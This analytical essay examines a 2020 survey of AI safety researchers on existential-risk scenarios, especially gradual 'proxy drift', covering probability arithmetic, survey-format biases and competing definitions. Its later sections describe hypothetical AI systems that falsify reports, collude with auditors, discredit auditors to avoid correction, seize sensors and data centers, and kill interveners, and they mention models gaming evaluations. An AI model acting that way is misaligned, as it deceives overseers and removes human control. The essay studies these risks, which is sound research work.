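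The authors concluded from the respondents' disagreement and low confidence that researchers should work out the existing scenarios in more detail and look for new ones. They thought this especially important because respondents considered "Superintelligence" no more probable than the other scenarios, even though it had received far more scrutiny. They considered the objection that progress might be difficult, since researchers had already tried to clarify these questions and still disagreed. They replied that few people had tried so far and that much of the easy work remained. That seems right for Part 1, which rested largely on one blog post and the discussion under it.

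### From a share to a probability

Turning the 18% share into a probability requires an estimate of the total risk. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, saw the full paper and reported a median of about 10% for an AI catastrophe of any kind. Taking 18% of 10% gives 1.8%, or roughly 2%.

One of the survey's authors reported that the mean probability of an AI catastrophe was 23%, more than twice the median, because some respondents gave very high estimates.

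| Probability of an AI catastrophe | Share for proxy drift | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 10% | Median, 10–12.5% | 1–1.3% |
| Median, 10% | Mean, 18% | 1.8% |
| Mean, 23% | Median, 10–12.5% | 2.3–2.9% |
| Mean, 23% | Mean, 18% | 4.1% |

These products run from 1% to about 4%, and none of them is what one would ideally want. Each respondent has a personal probability of catastrophe from proxy drift, and the average of these personal probabilities can differ greatly from the product of two averages. Take two invented respondents, Emma and Farid:

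| | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Share for proxy drift | Chance of catastrophe from proxy drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Farid | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| **Mean** | **26%** | **22.5%** | **1.65%** |

Emma and Farid both think a catastrophe from proxy drift is unlikely, and their estimates average 1.65%. Multiplying their mean chance of an AI catastrophe by the mean share they attribute to drift gives 26% × 22.5% = 5.85%, which is more than three times that average and higher than either person's estimate. The product is too high because Emma thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than Farid does but attributes a smaller share of the risk to drift.

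The product of the means can also be too low. If Emma and Farid swapped shares, Emma's chance of catastrophe from drift would be 50% × 40% = 20% and Farid's would be 2% × 5% = 0.1%. Their average would be 10.05%, but the product of the means would still be 5.85%. In general, the mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which is positive when people who answer high on one question tend to answer high on the other. Here the covariance is minus 4.2 percentage points before the swap and plus 4.2 after it.

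The published results do not include the covariance for the respondents. It might well be negative. Researchers who think an AI catastrophe is very likely often think so because they expect a takeover, which would leave little probability for drift alone. A negative covariance would put the average for proxy drift below the 4.1% that the two means suggest. But someone could also be pessimistic about AI because proxies seem so hard to avoid.

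Individual respondents must have differed widely on the probability of a catastrophe from proxy drift, because their probabilities of any AI catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten. A researcher at the bottom of that range could not give proxy drift more than 0.1%, even if it caused every catastrophe. A researcher at the top who gave proxy drift an ordinary 10% share of the risk would put the probability at 10%. Bensinger complained that the questionnaire offered too many very low answers. The list went down to 0.0001%, but nobody chose any of the three options below 0.1%.

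The 10% covers all six options, including wars between humans and deliberate misuse, as well as futures in which everybody survives. Astral Codex Ten therefore read it too broadly in summarizing it as the probability that unaligned AI will result in human extinction. If about half of the 10% belongs to the three AI-driven scenarios, misaligned AI accounts for roughly 5%, and part of that 5% is proxy drift, which need not kill anyone.

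Respondents also estimated the total risk under two other conditions:

| Condition | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, with no further safety or governance work by effective altruists and related groups | 25% | 32% |

Respondents estimated the shares only for a catastrophe at some unspecified time, so the 18% share may not apply to these figures. Multiplying the medians by it would give about 1% for proxy drift within 50 years and 4.5% without the further work. But proxy drift is gradual, so it might account for less of the risk in the next 50 years than later, unless AI progress is as rapid as Christiano expected. The lack of further safety work could also change the shares. If that work has concentrated on the lone superintelligence, stopping it might raise the risk of takeover much more than the risk of drift.

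### Field of work and changes of mind

Respondents tended to worry somewhat more about scenarios close to their own work. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical fields gave more to failures to solve hard optimization problems. Alexander estimated the difference from graphs he found hard to read, and put it at something like 10% against 15%. He called this fairly big in relative terms but small in absolute terms.

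His description does not separate Part 1 from the other AI-driven stories, so it is unclear how much of the difference concerns proxy drift. Even if all of it did, the average would depend little on who replied. Suppose technical researchers gave drift five points more than policy researchers. Raising the technical researchers' share of the sample from half to three quarters would then increase the average by only 1.25 points. The difference may arise because people choose a field out of fear of a certain scenario, or because they come to fear the scenario they study every day, and a survey would show the same result in either case.

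Alexander was more surprised by how similar the overall estimates were across scenarios. He had expected war and misuse to rank above speculative scenarios such as the lone superintelligence, partly because people armed with AI could destroy civilization before anyone builds the machines that a takeover or drift would require.

Timing may also help explain one of the survey's clearest results, that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The authors noted that these respondents might have come to think something else would probably happen first, and warned against assuming they no longer believed a single AI could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

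This effect can be strong. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to a lone superintelligence ruining the future and sees no other way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Later she becomes convinced that there is also a 10% chance of a ruinous AI-driven war before then. Her opinion of superintelligent machines hasn't changed, but the probability that one ruins the future falls from 10% to 9%, because it can now do so only in the 90% of futures without the war. The total risk is now 19%, so the superintelligence's share of it falls from 100% to 47%.

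Something similar probably happened to many researchers who joined the field early. According to the survey report, almost all the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who started in 2015 had one famous scenario to consider, and by August 2020 had several, including Christiano's two. The authors reported no corresponding change for Part 1, which Christiano had published only the year before, too recently for anyone to measure a long-term trend.

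## How a list of six options pulls the answers together

The 2020 survey had six options, so someone with no opinion could give each one 16.7%. The five named scenarios had averages between 15% and 18%. Few respondents answered evenly, which suggests that most did have opinions. But even people with opinions tend to move their estimates toward an equal split over the options they are shown, so part of the result for proxy drift may come from the number of options.

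### Partition dependence

Psychologists call this tendency partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it by asking about the same event in two ways. When asked how likely Sunday is to be hotter than any other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter and that it isn't, and their answers move toward 1/2. When asked how likely it is that the hottest day of next week will be Sunday, they tend to think of all seven days, and their answers move toward 1/7.

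In one experiment, 94 people answered three pairs of questions of this kind. Of those who saw the wording with many possibilities, 49% gave an answer at or near an equal split across them, compared with 19% of those who saw the yes-or-no wording. Relevant information did not remove the effect. In another experiment, participants read part of a letter recommending a job candidate and estimated the candidate's chance of getting the job. Their median answer was 40% with a yes-or-no wording and 23% with one that suggested ten possibilities.

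These groups were small. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans. The effect was weaker, but they still counted the replication as mostly successful. The job question, for example, gave medians of 70% and 50%. They found no consistent effect for a question about share prices, or for a choice between a sure payment and a bet on one company's shares.

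Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggested that people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little. In their five studies, this bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Sonnemann and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found clear evidence of it even when people had money at stake, in experimental markets where they traded on basketball and World Cup results.

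AI safety researchers know their subject well, which should make them less susceptible to the pull toward an equal split across the six options. But a mechanic can find out why a car broke down, while researchers have no past existential catastrophe from AI whose cause they could check. The respondents' low confidence in their own answers also suggests that many had little basis for departing from an equal split.

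### How strong the pull is

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, modeled a stated probability as a weighted combination of the equal split and the person's own assessment:

stated probability = λ/n + (1 − λ) × p

Here *n* is the number of options, *p* is the probability the person would give if the format had no effect, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the equal split. At λ = 0 the format makes no difference, and at λ = 1 the person gives each option 100%/*n*.

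Suppose a respondent would otherwise give proxy drift 5%, and λ is 0.5:

- With six options: 0.5 × 16.7% + 0.5 × 5% = about 11%.
- With three options: 0.5 × 33.3% + 0.5 × 5% = about 19%.

This is only an illustration, because nobody measured λ in the 2020 survey. The replication gives some idea of realistic values, though. If *p* and λ are the same for both wordings of a question, then subtracting one average answer from the other cancels the part that depends on *p*. What remains is λ times the gap between the two equal splits. For the Sunday question the averages were 5.3 points apart and the equal splits 35.7 points apart, so λ was about 0.15. The same calculation for all five questions, using the averages that Ding and Feldman reported, gives a wide range:

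| Question | Equal splits suggested by the two wordings | Average answers | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Sports | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
| Weather, one day of seven | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Job offer | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |
| Weather, five days of seven | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |

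These wordings only implied a set of possibilities, while the 2020 survey printed a list. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 308 Berkeley students were given explicit lists and estimated the probabilities of different numbers of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. One list had three options: fewer than five heads, exactly five, and more than five. The correct probabilities are 38%, 25% and 38%, but the students' average for each option was within about half a percentage point of one third.

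On a list of five options for the same coin, however, the students' answers were *less* even than the correct probabilities. The strength of the pull varies from list to list, so we can't get the right λ for AI catastrophes from experiments with coins or weather. The pull also varies between groups. Customers at a Pittsburgh food court gave answers to the same coin questions that were much closer to an equal split than the students' answers.

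Some of this pull may be reasonable. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on how people form probability judgments, explains it by supposing that people combine a few mental samples with a starting assumption that all the options are equally likely. Suppose a researcher imagines 20 AI catastrophes, one of them caused by proxy drift. If her starting assumption adds one case for each of the six options, she has 2 cases of drift out of 26, or about 8% rather than 5%. With 200 imagined catastrophes, 10 of them drift, she would have 11 out of 206, or 5.3%. Moving toward an equal split is then sensible caution for someone with little evidence, although the answer still depends on how many options somebody else put on the list.

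### What the survey's answers rule out

Nobody measured λ in the 2020 survey, but the published answers limit how large it could have been. Under the formula, every option gets at least λ/6, even if the respondent would otherwise have given it zero. With λ = 0.5, the lowest possible answer is 8.3%. But 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, so for them λ was at most 0.3. The earlier illustration therefore used a stronger pull than most respondents could have experienced.

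The disagreement between respondents also suggests that λ was below 0.5. The formula multiplies the difference between any two people with the same λ by 1 − λ. Answers for "Superintelligence" were on average 13 points from their mean of 16%, so if λ had been 0.5 for everyone, the average distance without the pull would have been 26 points. That is about the largest distance possible, and it would require every respondent to have answered either 0% or 100%. People who rated their own certainty at 2 out of 6 are unlikely to have held such views.

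Both limits depend on the weighted average being the right model. Suleymanov uses a different formula, which raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose that, without any pull, someone would give one of six options 0.1% and divide the rest equally. Under his formula with a power of 0.5, that person states 1.4% for the unlikely option, compared with 8.4% under the weighted average with λ = 0.5. So if his formula is the better one, a very low answer is weaker evidence against a strong pull.

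If everyone had the same λ, the weighted average can be reversed to estimate what respondents would have said about Part 1 without the pull:

| λ | Mean for Part 1 without the pull | Median for Part 1 without the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 10–12.5% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 7–11% |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 3–8% |

Removing the pull raises the mean slightly, because 18% is already above the equal split of 16.7%. The list could still have inflated the 18% if, for instance, people who doubted the drift story relied on the list more than those who believed it. Suppose half of the respondents would have given drift 5% and had a λ of 0.8, while the other half gave 22% and had a λ of zero. The average answer would be about 18%, but without the pull it would be 13.5%.

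The median is more sensitive to this pull. A typical respondent gave drift less than an equal share, so the pull would have raised that answer. The "about 10%" figure for the typical view of AI safety researchers might have been 7% in a different format.

The pull could instead have been toward a higher number. Suleymanov notes that when nobody tells people that their probabilities must total 100%, the total tends to exceed it, probably because they judge each option separately as a yes-or-no question. Each answer would then be pulled toward 50%, the equal split between yes and no. Under the formula, six such answers would total 100% plus 200% times λ. The averages in the 2020 survey total between 105% and 111%, which gives a λ of at most about 0.06 even if skipped questions explain none of the excess, so respondents evidently treated the six options as one list.

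None of this explains why the averages were so similar. Opposing views could have cancelled out and made the averages similar without any pull on individual answers, which is fairly plausible for five scenarios chosen for their prominence. It's impossible to tell from the published figures how much each explanation contributed. Two respondents who answered 5% and 31% for drift might have held exactly those views, or they might have held views of 0% and 37%, which a λ of 0.3 would turn into the same answers.

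### Splitting one danger into three options

The answers depend on which scenarios are listed separately, as well as on how many there are. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge the probability of an event from how it is described. Each description has some "support", meaning how strong the case for it seems, and its stated probability is its support divided by the total support of all the options. A broad description has no more support than its parts have together, and usually less, so listing the parts separately tends to raise their combined probability. Suleymanov mentions an insurance experiment in which many people would pay more to cover hospitalization for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", although the second policy covers everything in the first.

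Three of the survey's six options were versions of the worry about misaligned AI, and splitting one option into three can raise its total share. In an invented example, a single "misaligned AI" option has a support of 4, and war, misuse and "other scenarios" have 2 each, so misaligned AI gets 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the single option is replaced by a lone superintelligence, several influence-seeking AIs, and proxy drift, each with a support of 2, the three together get 6 out of 12, or 50%. In the actual survey, their combined average was 49%, close to the 50% they would get from an equal split over all six options.

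The formula with λ gives a similar result. If the list had four options, with only one for misaligned AI, a λ of 0.3 would lower the 49% to about 42%. That would weaken the authors' conclusion that respondents attributed half of the risk to misaligned AI, but not by much.

The comparison between drift and takeover has the same weakness. Takeover by influence-seeking AI got 32% and drift 18%, close to two shares against one, and the list had two takeover options and one for drift. The table shows what λ = 0.3 would do to these averages on other lists:

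| List | Proxy drift | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The survey's six options | 18% | 32% |
| One takeover option instead of two | 19% | 28% |
| Drift split in two, for companies and governments | 22% | 31% |

Takeover stays ahead on each list, but its lead falls from 14 points to 9. Since 0.3 is near the upper limit for most respondents, the list probably accounts for only part of the difference.

Catch-all options have the opposite problem. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge the possible reasons a car won't start. They showed students and experienced garage mechanics a fault tree, a diagram with a branch for each kind of failure, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and a final branch for "all other problems". Different versions had between four and eight branches. Both groups were quite insensitive to what a version left out,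 but they considered a kind of failure more important when its branch was split in two.

The catch-all should absorb the whole probability of any missing branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, describe how it absorbs only some of it, and they tested three explanations:

- People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't list.
- They may be unsure which causes belong under which branch.
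- They may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

Fox and Clemen argued that explanations of this sort can't account for all of partition dependence, and the formula shows why the catch-all would get too little probability even without them. Suppose a tree has eight branches, and a mechanic would give three of them and the catch-all 10% each, or 40% in total, before any pull toward equal probabilities. With λ = 0.3, his stated probabilities for the four add up to 43%. If someone removes the three branches, the catch-all should get the same 43%, but it gets 34% on the remaining list of five.

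"Other scenarios" had the highest average in the 2020 survey, 25%, although the fault-tree results would lead one to expect a low figure. With λ = 0.3, the average would have been about 29% without the pull. Unlike the people looking at fault trees, many of the respondents had spent years thinking about the subject, and some had unpublished scenarios of their own. They were also less likely to assume that the list was complete.

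If the survey had replaced "other scenarios" with three specific ones, then with the same λ the three would have received about 31% in total, and drift would have fallen from 18% to 17%. Their total could be higher if reading them reminded respondents of dangers they had overlooked. But some of those dangers might be variations on proxy drift, and counting them as drift would raise its share.

### Format effects in other AI surveys

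The evidence about cars and coins would matter less if AI researchers gave the same estimates whatever the format. AI Impacts, which has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, has tested this by randomly assigning them different versions of a question. The medians, at least, were fairly stable. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, though one specified that humans had failed to control AI and another set a limit of 100 years.

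Respondents to all three versions gave the probability of a single outcome, so their answers don't show what happens when the number of options changes. But the answers do suggest that the pull can be weak in this field. If researchers treat such a question as a choice between two possibilities, the equal split is 50%, and anyone who answers 5% or less must have a λ of at most 0.1. That includes at least half of the people who answered a version with a 5% median.

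Estimates of *when* advanced AI will arrive depend more on the format. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that framing the same definition differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it. The definition itself affects estimates even more. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

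The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a test that AI Impacts describes in its discussion of small probabilities. Researchers led by Ezra Karger told a group of people how unlikely some other events are, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked for their own estimates as "1 in X". The group's estimates for extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

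Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that this undermines ordinary answers. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. Someone who thinks the probability is tiny but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought more about the effects of very capable AI also give similar or somewhat higher estimates, even though they have had more time to compare the risk with other unlikely events. Even if the effect is real, someone would still have to show that the lower numbers are more accurate.

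The result probably matters more for the total risk than for drift's share of it. Something must have caused the catastrophe, so the six options can't all have tiny shares. Even for the total risk, offering tiny numbers isn't enough to produce tiny estimates, since nobody in the 2020 survey chose the smallest options.

### Testing the list itself

Researchers could measure the pull directly by randomly giving half the respondents the original six options and the other half four, with the two takeover stories and proxy drift combined into "misaligned AI". If the flat averages came only from disagreement, the combined share should be about 49% in both groups. With λ = 0.3, it should fall to about 42% in the group with the shorter list. A third list could combine only the takeover stories and keep drift separate, which would test the comparison that matters most for proxy drift.

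Finding enough people would be difficult. If individual answers for the combined share had a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 350 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 7.5 points. The 2020 survey went to only 135 people. Giving both lists to the same people a few weeks apart would require fewer respondents, but some would remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent.

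Another approach is to ask questions in which the pull cancels out. Clemen and Ulu reported preliminary evidence that analysts can reduce partition dependence by using the way probabilities add up in their model. Suppose λ is 0.3 and a respondent would give drift 5% and war 15% without the pull. On a list of three options (war, misuse and everything else), war gets 10% + 0.7 × 15% = 20.5%. If "drift or war" replaces war on the list, the combined option gets 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 24%. The equal split adds 10% to both answers, so it drops out of the difference, which is 3.5%. The differences for all six scenarios total 70%, so dividing drift's 3.5% by 0.7 recovers the original 5%. The method assumes that λ stays the same across lists of equal length, and respondents would need patience to answer so many questions.

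## Whether the proxy option excludes influence-seeking systems

Even a perfectly balanced list would not show how respondents understood Part 1. The option excluded catastrophes in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs, but it did not exclude any kind of AI system. Suppose a policing AI gathers money, allies and legal protection because these help it keep reported crime low. It seeks influence in the ordinary sense, but if it never dominates the world by itself and never joins other AIs in a catastrophic failure, it fits neither takeover description and the case still belongs in Part 1.

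### Three readings of Part 1

On a *tool reading*, the AI systems have no plans. One program ranks districts by expected burglary reports, another drafts letters that discourage complaints, and the police chief uses both because his bonus depends on the figures. The drift comes from the people and institutions. Someone who thinks bureaucracies already work like this might consider the mechanism almost certain. But the survey was about existential catastrophes, and a program without plans does nothing to stop the next government from deleting it. People who read the option this way probably give it low credence, unless they think institutions can trap themselves without help from machines.

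On an *obedient-agent reading*, the systems plan, negotiate and invent new methods, but give way when somebody with authority changes their target or switches them off. A catastrophe could still happen because nobody knows what the new target should be, or because people depend on the systems too much to switch them off. How likely someone thinks this is depends mostly on their opinion of human institutions. They might put the probability fairly high if they expect ruthless competition between companies and states, but would put it low if they expect people to ask the obedient AI to help fix the problem.

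On a *resisting-agent reading*, the systems also defend their measures against correction. For example, if an audit threatens the crime figures, the policing system delays the audit and discredits the auditor. It needs no separate desire for power to do this, only the goal of a higher score. Anyone who thinks power is useful for almost every goal should find this likely, since capable systems that pursue proxies would then tend to resist correction. But the same person may well count the result as a takeover under Part 2, which leaves very little probability for Part 1. This reading can therefore lead to some of the highest answers and some of the lowest.

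How a respondent interprets the proxy option can greatly affect their answer. Suppose one respondent, Gita, imagines 100 AI catastrophes, of which 2 involve only tools, 8 involve obedient agents, 15 involve agents that defend a proxy against correction, and 75 have nothing to do with proxies.

| What Gita counts as Part 1 | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Tools only | 2% |
| Tools and obedient agents | 10% |
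| All three | 25% |

Her opinion of the future is the same in every row. The survey's average of 18% for Part 1 may mix all of these answers, and the published results can't be used to separate them. Christiano's original post is evidence against the tool reading, since the companies it describes end up capturing regulators and the reformers face the combined optimization of millions of systems. But the survey's short description mentioned only AIs that pursue easily measured goals, which is consistent with all three readings.

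### Part 1 as a takeover

In September 2021, Sam Clarke, who co-wrote the survey, and Sammy Martin published a comparison of seven AI takeover scenarios, including Part 1. They sorted the scenarios by whether AI progress is sudden, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. All seven involve highly agentic AI, meaning systems that make and carry out plans. Clarke and Martin considered a takeover by non-agentic AI implausible, because such systems are by definition worse than humans at planning. They left open whether non-agentic systems could cause an existential catastrophe in some other way. The tool reading therefore falls outside their version of Part 1.

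In their account, Part 1 describes outer misalignment, where the training objective itself is at fault. For example, developers train a system to reduce reported crimes, and it ends up with exactly that goal. Part 2 describes inner misalignment, where training gives the system some unrelated goal, such as avoiding shutdown. This distinction is about where the goals come from, so it doesn't settle whether the systems seek influence, which could help with either kind of goal.

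Clarke and Martin saw no discrete point at which Part 1 becomes irreversible. The systems' goals gradually gain influence relative to human goals, until people have lost most of their control. They treated human survival as a separate question, and put the chance that the systems leave some humans alone at "maybe 50:50". They compared the training measures, which consist of human feedback and statistics such as unemployment, to a window through which a system views the world. In Part 1 the window is large and accurate, which makes it hard to kill everybody without making those measures worse.

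They also defined takeover very broadly, as any scenario in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. Nobody has to seize anything. Part 1 counts as a takeover on this definition, which changes how one would summarize the survey:

| Meaning of "takeover" | Options included | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Influence-seeking AI seizes control | "Superintelligence" and Part 2 | 32% |
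| AI with undesirable goals makes the most important decisions | "Superintelligence", Part 2 and Part 1 | About 50% |

Takeover's share of the risk rises from about a third to about half without any respondent changing an answer. A reader who sees the larger figure in one place and the 18% for proxy drift in another might add them and conclude that these stories cover 68% of the risk, which counts Part 1 twice.

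Clarke and Martin warned that they were interpreting other people's scenarios and could be wrong, although they had discussed the comparison with Christiano. They also published it a year after the survey. The comparison is good evidence of how one of the survey's authors understood Part 1 by then, but much weaker evidence of what the 75 respondents had in mind.

### When the systems control what people see

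In 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which starts much like Part 1 and ends with machines in control by force. AI runs factories, designs weapons and invests people's savings. Humans can no longer follow the details, so they judge everything by results. Early frauds include a financial adviser that puts its client into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the communications that would have revealed it.

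People fix each of these problems by penalizing frauds that come to light later, checking reports against satellite images, and auditing the auditors. These fixes work for a long time. The systems avoid any disaster that would be visible on camera, because it also shows up in the forecasts. But machines gradually take over building and maintaining the sensors, until no human can check whether the good news is true. Then the systems break into the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centers, and permanently replace the records with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

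These systems need no goal other than good reports. They take control because a human who can still correct the record might one day enter a bad report.

Clarke and Martin treated the difference between this story and Part 1 as one of degree. If the measures capture less of what people care about, they are easier to fake, and less capable AI can take control while keeping them looking good. So two respondents who agreed about what goals AI systems would have could still disagree about whether the result is drift or takeover, because one expected better sensors.

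No option in the survey clearly covered such a future. If neither takeover description fits, the exclusion doesn't apply, and a story that ends with humans dead or powerless counts under the option for losing "some" influence. Christiano published his second story after respondents had answered, so they couldn't have used it to resolve this.

Christiano's story differs from his main forecast in assuming that aligning AI is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected. In the discussion that followed, he called it somewhat improbable that the machines' goals would all be natural extensions of their training objectives. AI might instead acquire an arbitrary goal and perform well in training only to gain power. He expected that kind of failure to come somewhat earlier, because the systems would only have to stop people from taking back control, not fake a perfect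 world. This failure is close to Part 2, so a respondent who shared Christiano's doubts about pure proxy pursuit would have had reason to move some probability there.

### Later names for a gradual loss of control

By 2025 researchers were describing slow catastrophes in terms that no longer matched Part 1. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. For over a century, about 60% of economic output in the United States has gone to paying for labor. Governments rely on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. Once AI can do the work, institutions no longer need people for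 it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a badly chosen target. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it could happen even while every AI system correctly follows the goals it was given. For example, a thousand companies might each own an AI that does exactly what the shareholders want, while everybody else loses the bargaining power they had from being needed. Christiano, by contrast, described every machine in his 2021 story as misaligned and said they weren't trying to help people.

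Gradual disempowerment also covers culture, including AI companions that replace friends and ideologies that can spread without human believers. It could end with people staying rich but losing any say over where society goes, or with AI outbidding them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. A researcher could therefore consistently give gradual disempowerment 30% of the risk and Part 1 only 5%.

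The newer term also doesn't rule out AI that seeks power. The argument doesn't require coordinated power-seeking, but some of the futures it describes include AI-run states that work mainly to preserve themselves. If several such states stripped people of their remaining rights, a 2020 respondent might have called it a takeover.

Other classifications draw the boundary elsewhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents. Its definition includes small harms that weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe, and its worked example is mass unemployment that leaves people unable to afford food. Neither the definition nor the example requires a proxy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places gradual disempowerment beside three mechanisms described by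 the researcher Bales. AI may dominate people, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. The last, which he calls disenfranchisement, is the closest to Part 1 because AI can play that role without exercising power over anyone.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, separates passive from active loss of control. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competition forces them to. In active scenarios, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. Part 1 includes both kinds, with tools and obedient agents on the passive side and resisting agents on the active side. Passive loss of control also includes cases in which nothing is wrong with the target. For example, government ministers might follow an excellent AI adviser for so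 long that they forget how to govern. Some real behavior fits the division poorly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models have become better at finding loopholes in developers' evaluations. This can hide dangerous abilities from the testers, even if no model is trying to escape oversight.

Researchers have given passive scenarios much less attention, as the 2025 review noted. It added that they had described the paths from either kind of lost control to catastrophe only in general terms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its section on loss of control to active scenarios and discusses some related dangers in its section on human autonomy. One study cited in that section found that clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is useful evidence that people lose skills they stop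 practicing, but it falls far short of showing that a civilization could become unable to take back control of its decisions. The 2025 review calls the idea that such losses could accumulate across society highly speculative.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also sets aside passive scenarios to focus on power-seeking AI, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts gradual change as one route to losing control. So an estimate for "loss of control" may include or exclude proxy drift, depending on which definition the respondent knows.

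### Whether drift can last if no AI resists

The obedient-agent reading needs an explanation of why people never repair the damage. Carl Shulman's objection to Part 1, that people would use their fairly well-behaved AI to fix things, can be generalized. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but systems that accept correction leave repair possible, and over the centuries somebody will be unhappy enough to attempt it. If the drift still lasts forever, something must be defeating these attempts, and the obvious candidate is AI that seeks enough influence to protect itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* supports part of this argument, since it describes a system that resists correction as much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. But this comparison doesn't show that recovering from an unpredictable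 system is easy.

A small calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose people have a 10% chance of regaining control in each decade:

- Chance that the drift lasts 100 years: 0.9¹⁰ = about 35%.
- Chance that it lasts 300 years: 0.9³⁰ = about 4%.

If the chance that people regain control stays the same each decade, the drift is almost certain to end eventually. If the chance instead halves every decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the probability that people *never* regain control is about 81% (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ...). Both sides can agree that people could correct the drift at first. They disagree about whether the chance of correcting it falls over time, and whether it could fall without AI resisting.

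Dependence is one way this could happen. People without jobs can't strike, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies doesn't need their money, and automated police don't refuse orders. Attempts to help can make this worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. All this assumes that AI becomes better than humans at nearly everything and that people keep no human-run backups. A country could decide to keep human officials, human soldiers and power stations that people can run by hand, but this would be less efficient, and it is uncertain whether the country would keep doing it.

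Competition explains why people might not shut down the automated economy. In Christiano's 2021 story, they could still do so well after it begins to frighten them, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. This explains a delay better than a permanent failure to act, which would require the leading states to fail to reach an agreement every time they tried, for centuries. Competition is more dangerous in combination with dependence, because each decade of delay leaves people with less power to enforce an agreement once they reach one.

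The remaining possibility is that people can't tell what needs correcting. In the same story, people train watchdog systems to warn of danger. Such a system can always produce a frightening report, so people eventually can't tell real warnings from false ones. A commenter asked why an inspector AI wouldn't expose the plot to earn a reward. Christiano replied that people would train systems to explain the danger if humans could understand the explanation. His story therefore requires plans that don't look clearly bad to humans even after someone points out every catch. He considered this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations, and thought it more likely that AI would have time to help solve the problem first.

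Christiano thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, because people would have time to work on the problem. His story is set in a world that takes about three years to go from somewhat strange to unrecognizable, and he guessed the real transition would take between three and thirty years.

Bad information also only partly supports the idea of drift without influence-seeking. If people can't understand the reports because the world has become too complicated, no AI is resisting them. But an AI that falsifies reports so that nobody will interfere is already holding on to control, so it no longer fits the obedient-agent reading. Dependence and competition are better evidence for that reading, since both can keep people from stopping machines that would obey if told to stop.

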